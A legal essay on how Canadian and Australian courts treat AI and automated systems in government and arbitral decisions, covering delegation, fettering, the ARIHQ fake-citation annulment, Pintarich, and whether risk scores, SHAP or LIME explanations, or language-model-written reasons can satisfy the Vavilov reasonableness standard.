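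Under his second reason, that judicial review deals with fairness and reasonableness, AI can still matter, but only through its effect on one or the other. Grammond's remark about a "truncated vision" describes such an effect. He did not need the remark to decide *Khosravi*, so it carries less weight than the rest of the judgment. But in his later ruling on Juárez López, he also treated a tool's influence on the officer as something that evidence could prove. Weighing that evidence would make little sense if the tool's influence could never matter.

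The phrase about elevating "process over substance" suits reasonableness better than procedural fairness, which is about process. If an applicant never had a chance to answer a damaging fact, it should not matter whether the fact came from the officer's colleague or a risk model. Haghshenas did not argue that Chinook had introduced such a fact. The law also gives applicants like him little procedural fairness, because foreigners have no unqualified right to enter Canada and can usually apply again. Someone who stands to lose refugee status or a disability benefit is owed more procedural fairness, and *Haghshenas* does not decide what they could demand to know about the software.

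If Chinook is just a spreadsheet, as IRCC says, the leading Canadian authority on AI in government decisions did not involve any AI. The department can answer that Brown assumed it did and still found no fault, so his reasoning covers real AI too. That is logically fair, but the assumption was easy to make because nobody had shown him a score, a ranking or a generated summary, or asked how these affect the judgment of the person reading them. He did not have to say whether an officer who accepts nearly every suggestion on the screen has made the decisions.

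The ruling also has limited formal authority. One Federal Court judge's decision does not strictly bind another, and the Court did not certify a question for the Federal Court of Appeal in any of the four judgments. In *Haghshenas*, neither side proposed one. Prehar expects that a judge will eventually certify the question of whether IRCC's use of AI or advanced analytics makes a decision procedurally unfair, and advises lawyers to consult one another before choosing a case to raise it in.

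## Does a human have to make the decision?

In *Haghshenas*, the judge could call AI irrelevant because he had found that an officer made the decision. A court has to settle who made the decision before it considers whether the decision was reasonable. Statutes give powers to particular people and bodies, such as a minister, an immigration officer or a licensing tribunal, and judges defer to them because the legislature chose them. If someone or something else made the decision, the court has no reason to defer, even if the result is sensible.

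### Delegation and fettering

Delegation is unlawful when the holder of a power lets someone else exercise it without the statute's permission. That permission can be implied, since no legislature expects a minister to read every permit application. The holder can also take advice. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, cites *Muliadi*, a 1986 ruling on a visa officer who had adopted the conclusion of someone with no authority to decide. The Federal Court of Appeal held that the officer could get information from that person, but "it remained his duty to decide the matter".

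Fettering occurs when the person authorized to decide treats a rule, policy or tool as binding, even though the law requires a choice in each case. Agencies may write guidelines to keep decisions consistent, as long as officials still consider whether each case is an exception.

Suppose a statute lets officials waive a benefit debt for hardship, and the agency's software recommends refusing anyone with more than $5,000 in savings. An applicant writes that her savings will pay for her husband's funeral. One official reads the letter and thinks she deserves the waiver, but he fetters his discretion by refusing it because the screen shows "ineligible". Another official accepts the recommendation without opening the letter. That official has in effect let the software decide, and unless the statute allows that, she has delegated her power unlawfully.

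Under *Vavilov*, it is unreasonable for a decision-maker with wide discretion to fetter it, so judges can deal with fettering under the reasonableness test. Delegation is harder to classify. In a case about an arbitrator, the Canadian judge who has looked most closely at delegation to AI treated it as a procedural defect.

### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

Centre de Santé Osman provides residential care for adults under contract with Quebec's public health system. It claimed about $1.2 million for a period after signing its contracts when it had beds available but no residents. The regional health authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under the governing agreement, Osman then had 90 days to file a notice of disagreement. ARIHQ, the association that represents such residences, filed one in August 2024. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing and dismissed the claim as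 too late.

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), ARIHQ and Osman asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award. They argued first that the 90-day deadline unlawfully shortened the three years that Quebec law allows for a contract claim. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument, holding that an arbitrator's error of law is not a ground for annulment and that, in any case, the Quebec Court of Appeal had already upheld a contract that required notice of a claim within 120 days.

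Their second argument was that Jeanniot had delegated part of his decision to generative AI. His own legal analysis relied on five authorities that did not exist: an article, three court judgments and an arbitration award. The citation numbers for the three judgments led to unrelated cases. Jeanniot had cited the arbitration award to show that arbitrators accept 30-day limits in contracts, but the closest real match was a labour tribunal's ruling on a 30-day limit in a statute.

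Santé Québec, the public body that had taken over the health authority, replied that without expert evidence the judge could not find that Jeanniot had used AI. Sheehan disagreed, because a fact in a civil case needs only to be more likely than not, and he thought the invented authorities met that standard. He concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result. He annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

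False citations are good evidence that nobody checked the text, but weaker evidence that a program chose the outcome. Jeanniot may have decided for himself that a notice filed about two and a half years after the deadline was too late, and then had a language model write up the reasons. Sheehan answered that writing reasons is part of deciding. He quoted the Supreme Court's remark in *Baker* that drafting reasons can produce a better decision, and a Quebec Court of Appeal ruling that people who judge often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. An arbitrator who leaves the justification to a machine loses that chance to discover a mistake. Sheehan also relied on the parties' right to choose their arbitrator, the arbitrator's duty to keep deliberations secret, and public confidence in arbitration.

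The award may well have been correct, since Sheehan himself cited real authority for enforcing a notice deadline. He still annulled it because the false authorities were central to the reasoning, and a party could reasonably believe that the arbitrator would have reconsidered after properly reviewing the case law.

The judge did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and he saw nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool. Arbitrators may use research assistants, clerks, translators and help with citations, as long as they remain responsible for the drafting. An award with some false references could survive if the arbitrator had used AI very little or only on a minor issue. *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a commentary on Wolters Kluwer's arbitration blog, adds that using AI in drafting would not in itself have led to annulment if the arbitrator had verified his authorities.

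Sheehan did not apply the reasonableness test, because article 646 of Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure limits the grounds for annulling an award and unreasonableness is not one of them. He relied on failure to follow the applicable arbitration procedure, which requires a significant breach. He suggested that in judicial review a court might uphold a reasonable decision despite a procedural breach, but did not decide the point. That suggestion is doubtful for delegation, because courts review fairness separately from reasonableness, and deference makes little sense if the person the legislature chose never made the decision.

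### Does the ruling apply to government officials?

Sara Blake thinks so. She wrote a textbook on Canadian administrative law and acts only for clients who exercise statutory and regulatory powers. In *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, Blake (2026) reads Sheehan as applying an established rule that decision-makers must write their own reasons. Earlier cases barred them from delegating this to a party, a lawyer or tribunal staff, and she thinks Sheehan extended that bar to AI. She notes that the court will require proof of AI use, which invented authorities provided in this case, and that it left open whether AI could write insignificant parts of the reasons.

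The technology lawyer Barry Sookman reads the ruling more narrowly. He thinks the breach occurs when a decision-maker lets a language model settle the outcome and produce the reasons, rather than using it only as an aid. Paul Daly, in Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up*, sees a basic problem of sub-delegation, because the parties had appointed the arbitrator, not ChatGPT. The case was a private arbitration, but he considers it a warning for all adjudicators. He also thinks invented citations could justify making a decision-maker explain how they used AI, including the prompts they entered.

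Some of Sheehan's grounds do not apply to government. A visa applicant does not choose her officer, for example. His central ground does apply, because he also cited a Supreme Court ruling that a body with a statutory power must exercise it itself unless the statute allows otherwise. But Blake's rule about writing seems too strict for ordinary departments. In *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court accepted an analyst's report as the Registrar's reasons, and in *Baker* it accepted a junior officer's notes. Daly cites *Cojocaru* (2013), in which the Supreme Court allowed even a judge to incorporate a party's submissions into a judgment. If an official can adopt a colleague's draft after considering it, a court would need another reason to forbid her to adopt a model's draft in the same way.

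Quebec's courts have since set stricter guidelines for their own judges, after *La Presse* reported in March 2026 that a judge's decision cited fake case law. According to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026), the guidelines let judges use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, and to find information within a specified set of sources. Judges may not use it to analyse facts, assess credibility, determine an outcome or draft reasons. The guidelines do not bind government officials, but a tribunal could easily copy them.

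A court reviewing a government decision may be able to avoid the question of delegation. The Federal Court did not have to consider it in *Horvath*, the phantom-citation case that Mach reported. A judge can find reasons unreasonable because they rely on a nonexistent case, without asking who or what invented it. Delegation matters more when the reasons contain no such mistake.

### Statutes that let a system decide

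A legislature can remove much of the problem by authorising automated decisions. In 2015 Parliament added a part on electronic administration to the *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2001). Under section 186.1(5), in the text current to June 2026, the Minister may use an electronic system, "including an automated system", to make a decision or determination under the Act. An officer may also use such a system for these purposes, or to carry out an examination, if the Minister has made it available to the officer. The subsection begins "For greater certainty", which drafters use to confirm a power they believe already exists.

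After this, an applicant can hardly argue that an immigration decision is void merely because a computer produced it. The wording also means that, in law, the Minister or the officer makes the decision using the system, so someone must still answer for it in court.

The clause does not exempt the result from judicial review. It mentions the Minister and officers but not the members of the Immigration and Refugee Board, the tribunal that decides refugee claims. It also would not cover an officer who pasted a file into a chatbot on his own phone, because the Minister did not supply the chatbot.

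The hardest question is whether a system could refuse an application like Mavis Baker's, where the official has to weigh a family's hardship. The word "decision" is broad enough to cover such a refusal. But Parliament put the clause among provisions on electronic signatures, documents and payments, which would be a strange place to abolish a duty to consider someone's personal circumstances. The clause is probably better read as letting a system produce the decision while leaving intact whatever the rest of the Act requires the decision-maker to consider. On that reading, a system that applied a fixed cut-off to hardship cases would have statutory authority but would still fetter the Minister's discretion.

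Australian drafters address more of these questions in advance. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts the country's federal bills, tells departments that a system needs express legislative authority to make a decision under an Act. The bill should also make a person, named by title, ultimately responsible, usually by treating the system's decision as that person's own. The office distinguishes decisions based on objective criteria from those that need judgment, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person" to hold a licence. It warns departments that Senate committees will check whether the system could fetter a discretion by applying its criteria inflexibly.

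### Pintarich: can there be a decision without thought?

Where no statute settles the matter, a court may have to determine whether a computer-generated letter is a decision. Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. In December 2014 an official typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system generated and sent a letter that the official had not read. The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this sum as including interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later called the letter a mistake and cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

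In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the letter naturally meant that the payment would clear the whole debt. Two of them still ruled against Pintarich, holding that a decision generally needs both a conclusion that someone has reached through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. The official had concluded that Pintarich could have more time to pay but had reached no conclusion about the interest. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare.

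Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation that a decision involves human thought was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since several departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions. He would have asked whether the official's conduct was part of the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He mainly worried that an agency could disown a letter by pointing to a difference between what its official had thought and what the letter said. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare. In October 2018, Australia's High Court refused to hear an appeal (Tax Institute, 2018).

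Kerr's argument is stronger where automated systems are concerned. In this case, the majority's rule protected the agency from a promise made in its own name, even though the rule sounds like a protection for people who want a human to consider their case. It could also hurt someone whom a system had refused, because she might have no "decision" to challenge. The majority did say that their general statement might not suit every issue, and the case did not involve a fully automated system. *Deliberation and automation*, an Australian journal article about the case, argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of "decision".

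*Pintarich* does not bind Canadian courts. It would also be hard to apply to Canadian immigration, where section 186.1(5) assumes that a minister can make a decision by using an automated system. If a decision needed human thought, IRCC's system would not be making decisions when it approves electronic travel authorizations without an officer. But a Canadian agency whose statute has no such clause might rely on the case to avoid honouring a generous letter.

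### McCann's argument about discretion

McCann would let an algorithm decide only where the law leaves little or no discretion, even if a statute authorizes its use. In Vancouver, a dog owner who supplies the required information and pays the fee gets a licence, so nothing is lost if a computer issues it. Deciding whether a dog has a known tendency to attack, and so must wear a muzzle, requires a person's judgment. Legislatures can also remove discretion on purpose. For example, British Columbia's *Wildlife Act* lets the minister distribute some hunting permits by lottery.

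McCann's central claim is that an algorithm is "not a site of discretion". In public law, he argues, discretion combines a power to choose an outcome with a duty to reason in good faith about the relevant factors in the particular person's case. An algorithm either follows fixed instructions, which fetters discretion, or includes some randomness, which is arbitrary. This remains a problem even if the algorithm matches the decisions that officials would have made, because people are legally entitled to an exercise of discretion rather than to any particular result.

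On this view, the people around the software exercise the discretion when they choose to use it, select and design it, enter the data, and decide what to do with the output. McCann worries that designers and purchasers set policy without seeing its effects, while front-line staff stop feeling responsible for the results.

The idea that a computer either follows fixed instructions or acts randomly fits rule-based systems well and most predictive models fairly well. It does not fit a language model, which can respond to a letter about funeral savings that no programmer anticipated. Sheehan's judgment has the same weakness, because he described computer programs as following a programmed logic towards a predetermined result, even though the case was about text that a language model had apparently made up.

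McCann's point about responsibility is more durable because it applies even to a more flexible program. A legislature that gives someone a discretion wants a person who will commit to the decision and can answer for it. This is a good reason to read a general automation clause narrowly. A legislature could still have a machine make discretionary decisions if it made that intention clear and the result did not breach the constitution.

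### What makes a decision the official's own

In McCann's imaginary example of a tool used properly, an animal shelter trains an algorithm to read adoption forms and recommend approving the applicant, rejecting them or looking further. An employee sees the recommendation, checks whatever the algorithm has highlighted, and looks through the rest of the form for any reason to disagree. She finds none and follows the recommendation. McCann considers the decision the employee's own, although the employee added nothing to the result, because she looked at the form herself and could have disagreed.

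Working conditions can take away either of those. An official who approves two hundred recommendations in four hours has 72 seconds for each, which might be enough for a dog licence but not for a business plan. McCann warns that if an agency sets targets that staff can meet only by relying on the tool, they may never form their own opinions. He draws on Supreme Court cases about tribunals whose members discuss draft decisions to keep them consistent. Members may consult one another, but a superior cannot force them to, and those who heard the case must remain free to decide it. In *Tremblay* (1992), the Court objected to a referral process aimed at "a prior consensus by persons not responsible for deciding the case". McCann infers that an agency should not require staff to use a tool for discretionary decisions unless the legislature has told it to.

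An official can meet all these conditions and still rely on the advice more than she realises. McCann cites a 2021 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, who found that a risk-assessment algorithm can improve people's estimates of risk while making people more cautious, which leads to more negative decisions. In a visa office, that would mean more refusals by officers who had read every file and delegated nothing. The rules on delegation and fettering would not cover these refusals.

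There appear to be no figures from 2025 or 2026 on how often Canadian officials overrule a system's advice, and a percentage alone would be hard to interpret. If officials accept 98 out of 100 recommendations, they may be carefully checking a tool that is right 98 times, or they may be accepting nearly everything without checking. It would be more useful to know how often they reject wrong advice. A department could measure this by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue, with a safeguard so that no real applicant is harmed, and counting how many of them its officials reject.

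Without such evidence, an applicant who suspects that an official rubber-stamped the decision has to argue from its text, as ARIHQ did. A federal directive requires a human to make the final decision in higher-impact cases, but an official's name on a refusal does not show whether she read the file.

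## Can a score or prediction count as reasons?

Suppose an official refuses a visitor visa because a predictive model rated the applicant high-risk, and the refusal letter gives only the score and how the model calculated it. The applicant can see where the score came from, but under the reasonableness test she can also ask why it justifies refusing her. The calculation may not show that, even if she can check it by hand.

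### A score that anyone can check

A hypothetical model estimates the risk that a visitor will stay in Canada after her visa expires. It starts at −1.0 and adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each of four features.

| Feature of the application | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −1.0 |
| No prior travel | +1.2 |
| Self-employed | +0.8 |
| Country group | +0.9 |
| Owns property | −1.1 |
| **Total** | **0.8** |

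The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. On this scale a model can add up separate factors and convert the total, z, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A total of zero gives a probability of 50 per cent. An applicant with all four features has a total of 0.8, which gives 69 per cent. The department refuses anyone above 60 per cent.

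Without the country-group term, her total would be −0.1, or 47.5 per cent, and she would pass. Her country group was therefore decisive, but she could not have learned this from a letter that mentioned only her travel history and her business.

However, two other factors are decisive by the same arithmetic. If she had travelled before, her total would be −0.4, or 40 per cent. If she worked for an employer, it would be 0.0, or 50 per cent. An official who wants to name the one factor that tipped the score therefore has three correct answers and can choose whichever is easiest to defend.

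### The three demands applied to the score

The score's arithmetic is easier to follow than most human reasoning. Nobody can say how much weight the officer in *Safarian* gave to the applicant's being single. But *Vavilov* requires reasons that a reader can follow all the way to the legal conclusion, which here is that the official is not satisfied that the applicant will leave Canada on time. The calculation only produces the figure of 69 per cent. The refusal also depends on the 60 per cent cut-off, which somebody in the department chose. She would have passed with a cut-off of 70, so reasons that don't explain the choice of 60 leave out a step that affected the outcome.

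The letter does well on transparency because it gives her the whole calculation, which a letter that said only "high risk" would not do. But the full list of terms doesn't show what the model learned to predict. If its designers trained it on visitors who overstayed, they had no outcomes for the people whom officers had refused, since those people never had the chance to leave on time. If they trained it on officers' past decisions, as IRCC does for its sorting models, the score estimates how likely officers were to refuse someone like her, so it would be wrong to call it a "risk of overstaying".

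Justification is the hardest demand for the score to meet. The +0.9 summarises what happened with other people from certain countries, but it doesn't show why that bears on whether this applicant will leave. An official might have an explanation, such as a recent war, which the applicant could answer by showing that her town is safe, but the +0.9 gives her no explanation to answer. Even if the model's percentages are exactly right, 31 of every 100 applicants with her score would go home on time, and the score gives no reason to think she isn't one of them.

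Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, includes among the core principles of administrative law that agencies judge people individually and by criteria they have announced. Human officials also generalise. The officer who called Farshid Safarian "single, mobile, not well established" judged him as a type, and the Federal Court found that officer's reasons illogical. Written out in words, the visa score would look much like those notes (no travel, self-employed, from one of these countries), and attaching numbers to the phrases doesn't connect them to the person any better.

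The score also can't reflect her explanations. Suppose she is a dentist who employs twelve people, and her application includes a letter saying she has patients booked for the month after her return. Her self-employment is then a strong reason to go home, but the model still adds 0.8 because it has no term for the letter. *Vavilov* requires officials to grapple with an applicant's central arguments, and an argument can affect this model's score only if the designers turned it into a feature in advance.

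A decision based on a points total can be lawful. Canada selects some skilled workers with a points system for factors such as age, education and language ability. The regulations set the points for each factor and require the Minister to set the pass mark. An official who refuses someone for having too few points can cite those rules, so the score legally justifies the refusal. No such rules authorize the weights in the invented visa model.

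### Explaining models that nobody can read

Many predictive models are far more complicated. A neural network may combine hundreds of features, so that the effect of self-employment depends on the applicant's age, country and savings. Lord Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, said in a speech that humans cannot predict the results of such programming, "however well informed" they are. Engineers therefore use a second program to explain the first. Some produce feature attributions, which assign each feature a share of the output. Others produce counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the application that would have altered the result.

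LIME, one of the two best-known attribution methods, makes many slightly altered copies of an application and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple additive formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original application. The explanation consists of the numbers in that formula, which look like the terms in the visa example. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that LIME explains this substitute formula, which may not behave like the model itself. Two runs on the same application can also produce different explanations, because LIME alters the copies at random.

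SHAP, the other well-known method, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, with the features as the players. It starts with the model's average output and reveals the applicant's features one at a time, recording how much each one changes the expected output. A feature's share is its average effect over every possible order. Thirty features have more than a billion possible combinations, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample of them.

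The visa model is simple enough that its SHAP shares can be calculated exactly. If the features vary independently, each feature's share in log-odds is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value (1 if she has the feature) and the average value in the comparison group. Suppose 60 per cent of all applicants have no prior travel, 20 per cent are self-employed, 30 per cent come from the country group and 40 per cent own property. The last column compares the applicant only with people from her own country group, assuming the other percentages are the same there.

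| Feature | Weight in the model | SHAP share, all applicants | SHAP share, own country group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior travel | +1.2 | +0.48 | +0.48 |
| Self-employed | +0.8 | +0.64 | +0.64 |
| Country group | +0.9 | +0.63 | 0 |
| Owns property | −1.1 | −0.66 | −0.66 |

Self-employment now counts most against her because it is unusual, although it has the smallest of the three positive weights. In the last column, her country group has no effect because everyone she is compared with shares it. Both columns are correct SHAP explanations of the same score. A department that wanted to keep nationality out of its refusal letters could choose the second comparison.

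### How accurate are the attributions?

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives small examples in which SHAP is misleading even when calculated exactly. One model has two yes-or-no features. The output is 1 whenever the first is "yes". When the first is "no", the output is −0.5 if the second is "no" and 1.5 if it is "yes". For a person with "yes" on both, only the first feature matters, since changing the second would leave her output at 1.

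SHAP starts from the average output of the four possible people, 0.75. Revealing the first feature raises this to 1, a gain of 0.25. In the other order, revealing the second feature raises the average to 1.25, and revealing the first then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The gain and loss cancel out, so the first feature gets a share of zero even though it settled the output, while the irrelevant second feature gets 0.25. These averages are correct, but someone who sees a zero next to a feature in her refusal letter will conclude that it made no difference.

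The same researchers compared SHAP with their own tool, which credits a feature when fixing it helps to guarantee the output. They scored the agreement between the two rankings from 0 to 1, looking mainly at the top few features. Average agreement was 0.84 on a simple dataset about irises but below 0.5 on eight of the eleven datasets. It was 0.37 on income data, even though the model was a logistic regression, as in the visa example. Their conclusion of "essentially no correlation" is too strong for the iris dataset, and they judged SHAP by their own preferred definition of importance.

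*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) relies less on a rival definition and compares SHAP's results with the wiring of an unusual kind of neural network. On average, 47 per cent of the features that SHAP marked as relevant had no working connection to the network's hidden layer, so they could not have affected the output through it.

Explanations can also change when the prediction doesn't. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), researchers grouped people's ages into bands. With three bands, the typical SHAP explanation shifted by about 5 per cent of the total attribution, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking but not at the top. With five or more bands, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between two runs on identical data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) raises the same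 problem for characteristics such as age and race, where a high share of the attribution could prompt a legal challenge. A technician's choice of age bands could therefore affect whether an applicant suspects discrimination.

The accuracy of explanations depends heavily on the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested explanations of many models that performed about equally well. On California house prices, SHAP and LIME each failed the faithfulness test 6 per cent of the time. On wine quality, which the models predicted from eleven correlated chemical measurements, SHAP failed 26 per cent of the time and LIME 20 per cent. Both methods did far better than random explanations would have. Visa files are probably more like the wine data, because income, property and steady work tend to be correlated.

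Applicants whom a model has misjudged may also get worse explanations than those it judged correctly, even though they need them most. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that explanations tended to be less faithful in cases that the models got wrong, especially with LIME.

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the typical correlation between two methods' rankings was below 0.5. Two methods can disagree without either being faulty, because they often calculate different things, as the two SHAP columns above do. A department therefore can't present one ranking as the explanation without saying what it compared. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation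 Faithfulness* (2026) argues that "faithful" isn't fully defined until someone specifies what the explanation is for. An applicant deciding whether to sue mostly wants to know whether a different fact would have changed the result.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation addresses that question directly, because the software looks for a small change that would move an application to the other side of the cut-off. One common method adjusts the application step by step, balancing the need to change the result against the need to stay close to the original. Another looks for similar people who got the favourable result and moves the application towards theirs. In the visa example, prior travel, a job with an employer, or a different country group would each change the result on its own.

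*RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods for finding changes to a person's data that would reverse an unfavourable prediction. It tested them on several datasets, using up to 50 people with unfavourable predictions each time. On data about criminal reoffending, one of the oldest methods found a successful change for everyone when the model was linear, but for only 74 per cent when it was a neural network. Another method's success rate fell from 100 to 38 per cent, and a third's from 100 to zero. Some methods changed all seven features, which hardly helps a person understand what went wrong.

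Advice that works on one model can also fail once the model changes. Ahmed and colleagues tested seven methods designed to give advice that still works after a model changes, checking the advice against a neural network trained on different credit data. Between 34 and 100 per cent of the advice still worked, depending on the method. An applicant who spends two years building up a travel history could find that the department has retrained its model and still refuses her.

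For a court, the more serious problem is that such an explanation can leave out factors the applicant can't change. Designers usually tell the software not to suggest impossible changes, and Ahmed and colleagues locked sex and age in the income data for that reason. This makes for sensible advice, but the visa applicant would learn only that a trip abroad could have saved her application, and not that a different nationality would also have saved it.

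### Can an agency justify a prediction that nobody understands?

Lang (2021), in *Reviewing Algorithmic Decision Making in Administrative Law*, thinks that Canadian agencies must either give up systems that can't be accurately explained or weaken their duty to give reasons. He compares a person who recognises a duck by its bill with a deep learning system (a neural network with many layers) that may rely on the landscape behind the bird. He expects courts to find a breach of procedural fairness when an important decision comes with no reasons at all.

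Lang would not weaken the duty to give reasons merely to make decisions faster. When little is at stake, he might let an agency describe in general terms how its system works and what range of results it produces. He is firmest that it is better for an agency to admit it used an inexplicable system than to make up reasons that played no part in the result.

Lang's claim that deep learning is impossible to explain goes too far, because the attributions in the 2026 tests were much better than random. But an official who can't tell whether the explanation on her screen is accurate still shouldn't give it to someone as the reason for a refusal. Lang also wrote mainly about procedural fairness, and under *Newfoundland Nurses*, bad reasons, unlike missing ones, do not breach it. An applicant given bad reasons would do better to argue that the decision is unreasonable. *Maintaining Legitimacy* (Henderson,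 2025) discusses automated decisions in terms of reasonableness.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023) argue in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* that when an agency gives someone reasons, it treats her as a rational person who can understand and judge what the state has done to her. They object only to predictions that nobody can verify independently at the time. A face-recognition match is different because an official can compare the two photographs.

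They reject two common defences of such predictions. One is that an agency can explain how it designed the algorithm, even if it can't explain a particular output. They imagine an official who denies someone a benefit and won't say why, but explains who appointed her, under what law, and how carefully she avoids bias. Her explanation may be true and useful, but the person still doesn't know why they were denied the benefit.

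Sarid and Ben-Zvi reject the other defence, that human brains are black boxes too, because it confuses causes with reasons. Brain chemistry may cause a decision, but judges don't ask about it. They ask for what philosophers call motivating reasons, the considerations that the decision-maker believed favoured the decision. For example, a lactose-intolerant person may refuse a cake because she believes it contains milk. That is her reason even if she is wrong about the cake, and other people can discuss it with her. People sometimes misreport their reasons, but Sarid and Ben-Zvi answer that occasional errors don't make human reasoning incomprehensible in general.

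An agency might still argue that the algorithm's track record is a good reason to trust it. This is a second-order reason, meaning a reason to rely on someone else's assessment rather than a reason for the result itself. Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept such reasons where the facts leave a question open and someone has to choose. A prediction is different because it is supposed to rest on facts about the case that make one answer more likely, and the agency acts on those facts without being able to tell the person affected what they are.

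Their distinction between causes and reasons also applies to models that people can read, which they exempt. The visa model is completely readable, but its arithmetic only explains what caused the 69 per cent. The +0.9 becomes an official's reason only if the official believes that people from those countries are more likely to stay, has grounds for that belief, and thinks it holds for this applicant. Replacing a neural network with a simple scorecard makes the score easier to challenge, but somebody still has to supply the justification.

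Sarid and Ben-Zvi conclude that inscrutable predictions are always morally objectionable to some degree, though better services may often outweigh the objection. They also worry about the cumulative effect of such predictions. The sociologist Max Weber described modern life as "disenchanted" because people believe they could find out how anything works if they wanted to, and a state that ran on unexplained predictions would weaken that belief. A Canadian judge can't weigh the objection against the benefits in the same way. If the law requires reasons, she has to ask whether they justify the decision, however much money the model saves.

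A statute could change what counts as a justification. Sarid and Ben-Zvi note that an official can more easily connect a prediction to her legal duty if the law expressly requires her to use the algorithm. The Canadian immigration statute lets officers use automated systems, but it doesn't make any score a ground for refusal.

### Using the score only as evidence

An official could avoid much of this difficulty by writing her own legal reasons and treating the score as one piece of evidence. *Haghshenas* supports this approach, and *Vavilov and Generative AI*, a law journal article, argues that *Vavilov* is about how cogent the stated reasons are, whatever produced them.

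One way to test this reply is to delete the score from the reasons and see whether the rest still supports the refusal. If the official wrote that the applicant's tax records show no income from her business for three years and that the property she listed belongs to her brother, those reasons would stand without the score. If the official instead wrote that the applicant has never travelled, is self-employed and has a high risk score, deleting the score would leave only two thin generalisations. The official would also have counted both of them twice, because they are already in the score. The only other factor in the score that counts against her is her country group, so the official would be relying on nationality without mentioning it.

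If the reasons depend on the score, the official has to justify relying on it. She would need to explain what the model predicts and why its generalisations fit this applicant, much as *Pepa* requires a tribunal to explain why a precedent applies. Officials also rely on laboratory results that they couldn't explain themselves, but a blood test measures something in the applicant's own body, whereas a risk score is based mostly on how other people behaved. A model's measured accuracy helps to show that it is worth consulting, but not that this applicant is a typical case.

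Lang's worry about invented reasons applies here too. Like a warning keyword in Chinook, a score of 69 per cent could lead an official to look for grounds to refuse, and the grounds she writes down might be sound. In Sarid and Ben-Zvi's terms, her justification would not be her motivating reason. They cite a 2019 census case in which the US Supreme Court insisted that agencies "offer genuine justifications for important decisions". A Canadian applicant could make a similar argument, but she would need evidence of the official's real reason. Szot (2025), in *Algorithm in the Structure of Administrative Decision-Making*, a Polish article, argues that opaque systems leave individuals with a burden of proof that they can't meet, and proposes a minimum standard of "algorithmic justification" to reverse that burden.

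Lang also objects that human review means deciding everything twice, which wastes the time the software was supposed to save. Less time is wasted if officials examine only the files that the system doesn't approve, as IRCC says its officers do for visitor visas.

Agencies could make the evidence-only approach more credible by changing when officials see the score. An official could read the file and record a provisional view before looking at the score, then note whether the score changed her mind and why. The file would then contain some evidence of the score's influence. Or the department could use the score only to decide which applicants to question further. The dentist would get a letter asking about her business, and the official would decide based on her staff and appointment book. The +0.9 would no longer count towards a refusal, but people from her country group would still get more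 of those letters than anyone else.

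## Can reasons written by a language model pass the test?

A language model can provide the explanation that a risk score lacks. It could take the dentist's file and write three paragraphs that discuss her twelve employees and her appointment book, name the legal requirement that she leave Canada on time, and conclude that she has or hasn't met it. A reader could follow the reasoning from the evidence to the result, as *Vavilov* requires. Scholars disagree about whether a court should care that a program wrote the paragraphs and that something the paragraphs don't mention may have determined the result.

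### Diab's argument

The law professor Robert Diab argues in *Vavilov and Generative AI* that reasons written by a language model can pass the test. Earlier scholars and policymakers assumed that AI could never meet the requirement in *Vavilov* for transparent and intelligible reasons, because software could not give reasons and nobody could interpret its inner workings. Diab thinks language models can now give reasons. In recent experiments, models given the parties' submissions and the relevant legal materials wrote persuasive reasons grounded in law.

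A language model's inner workings remain obscure even when it writes reasons. One response is that an AI decision is still unreasonable, however good its reasons look, because its true basis is a technical process that nobody can inspect. Diab prefers the opposite response, that *Vavilov* is about how cogent the stated reasons are, not how they were produced. On this view, if a court would accept a set of reasons from a human official, it should accept the same reasons from a model. He cautiously presents this as a possibility that *Vavilov* leaves open. Daly, Kennedy and Mancini summarise his answer as "yes" with caveats in *Vavilov at 5*, their preface to the volume that contains his article.

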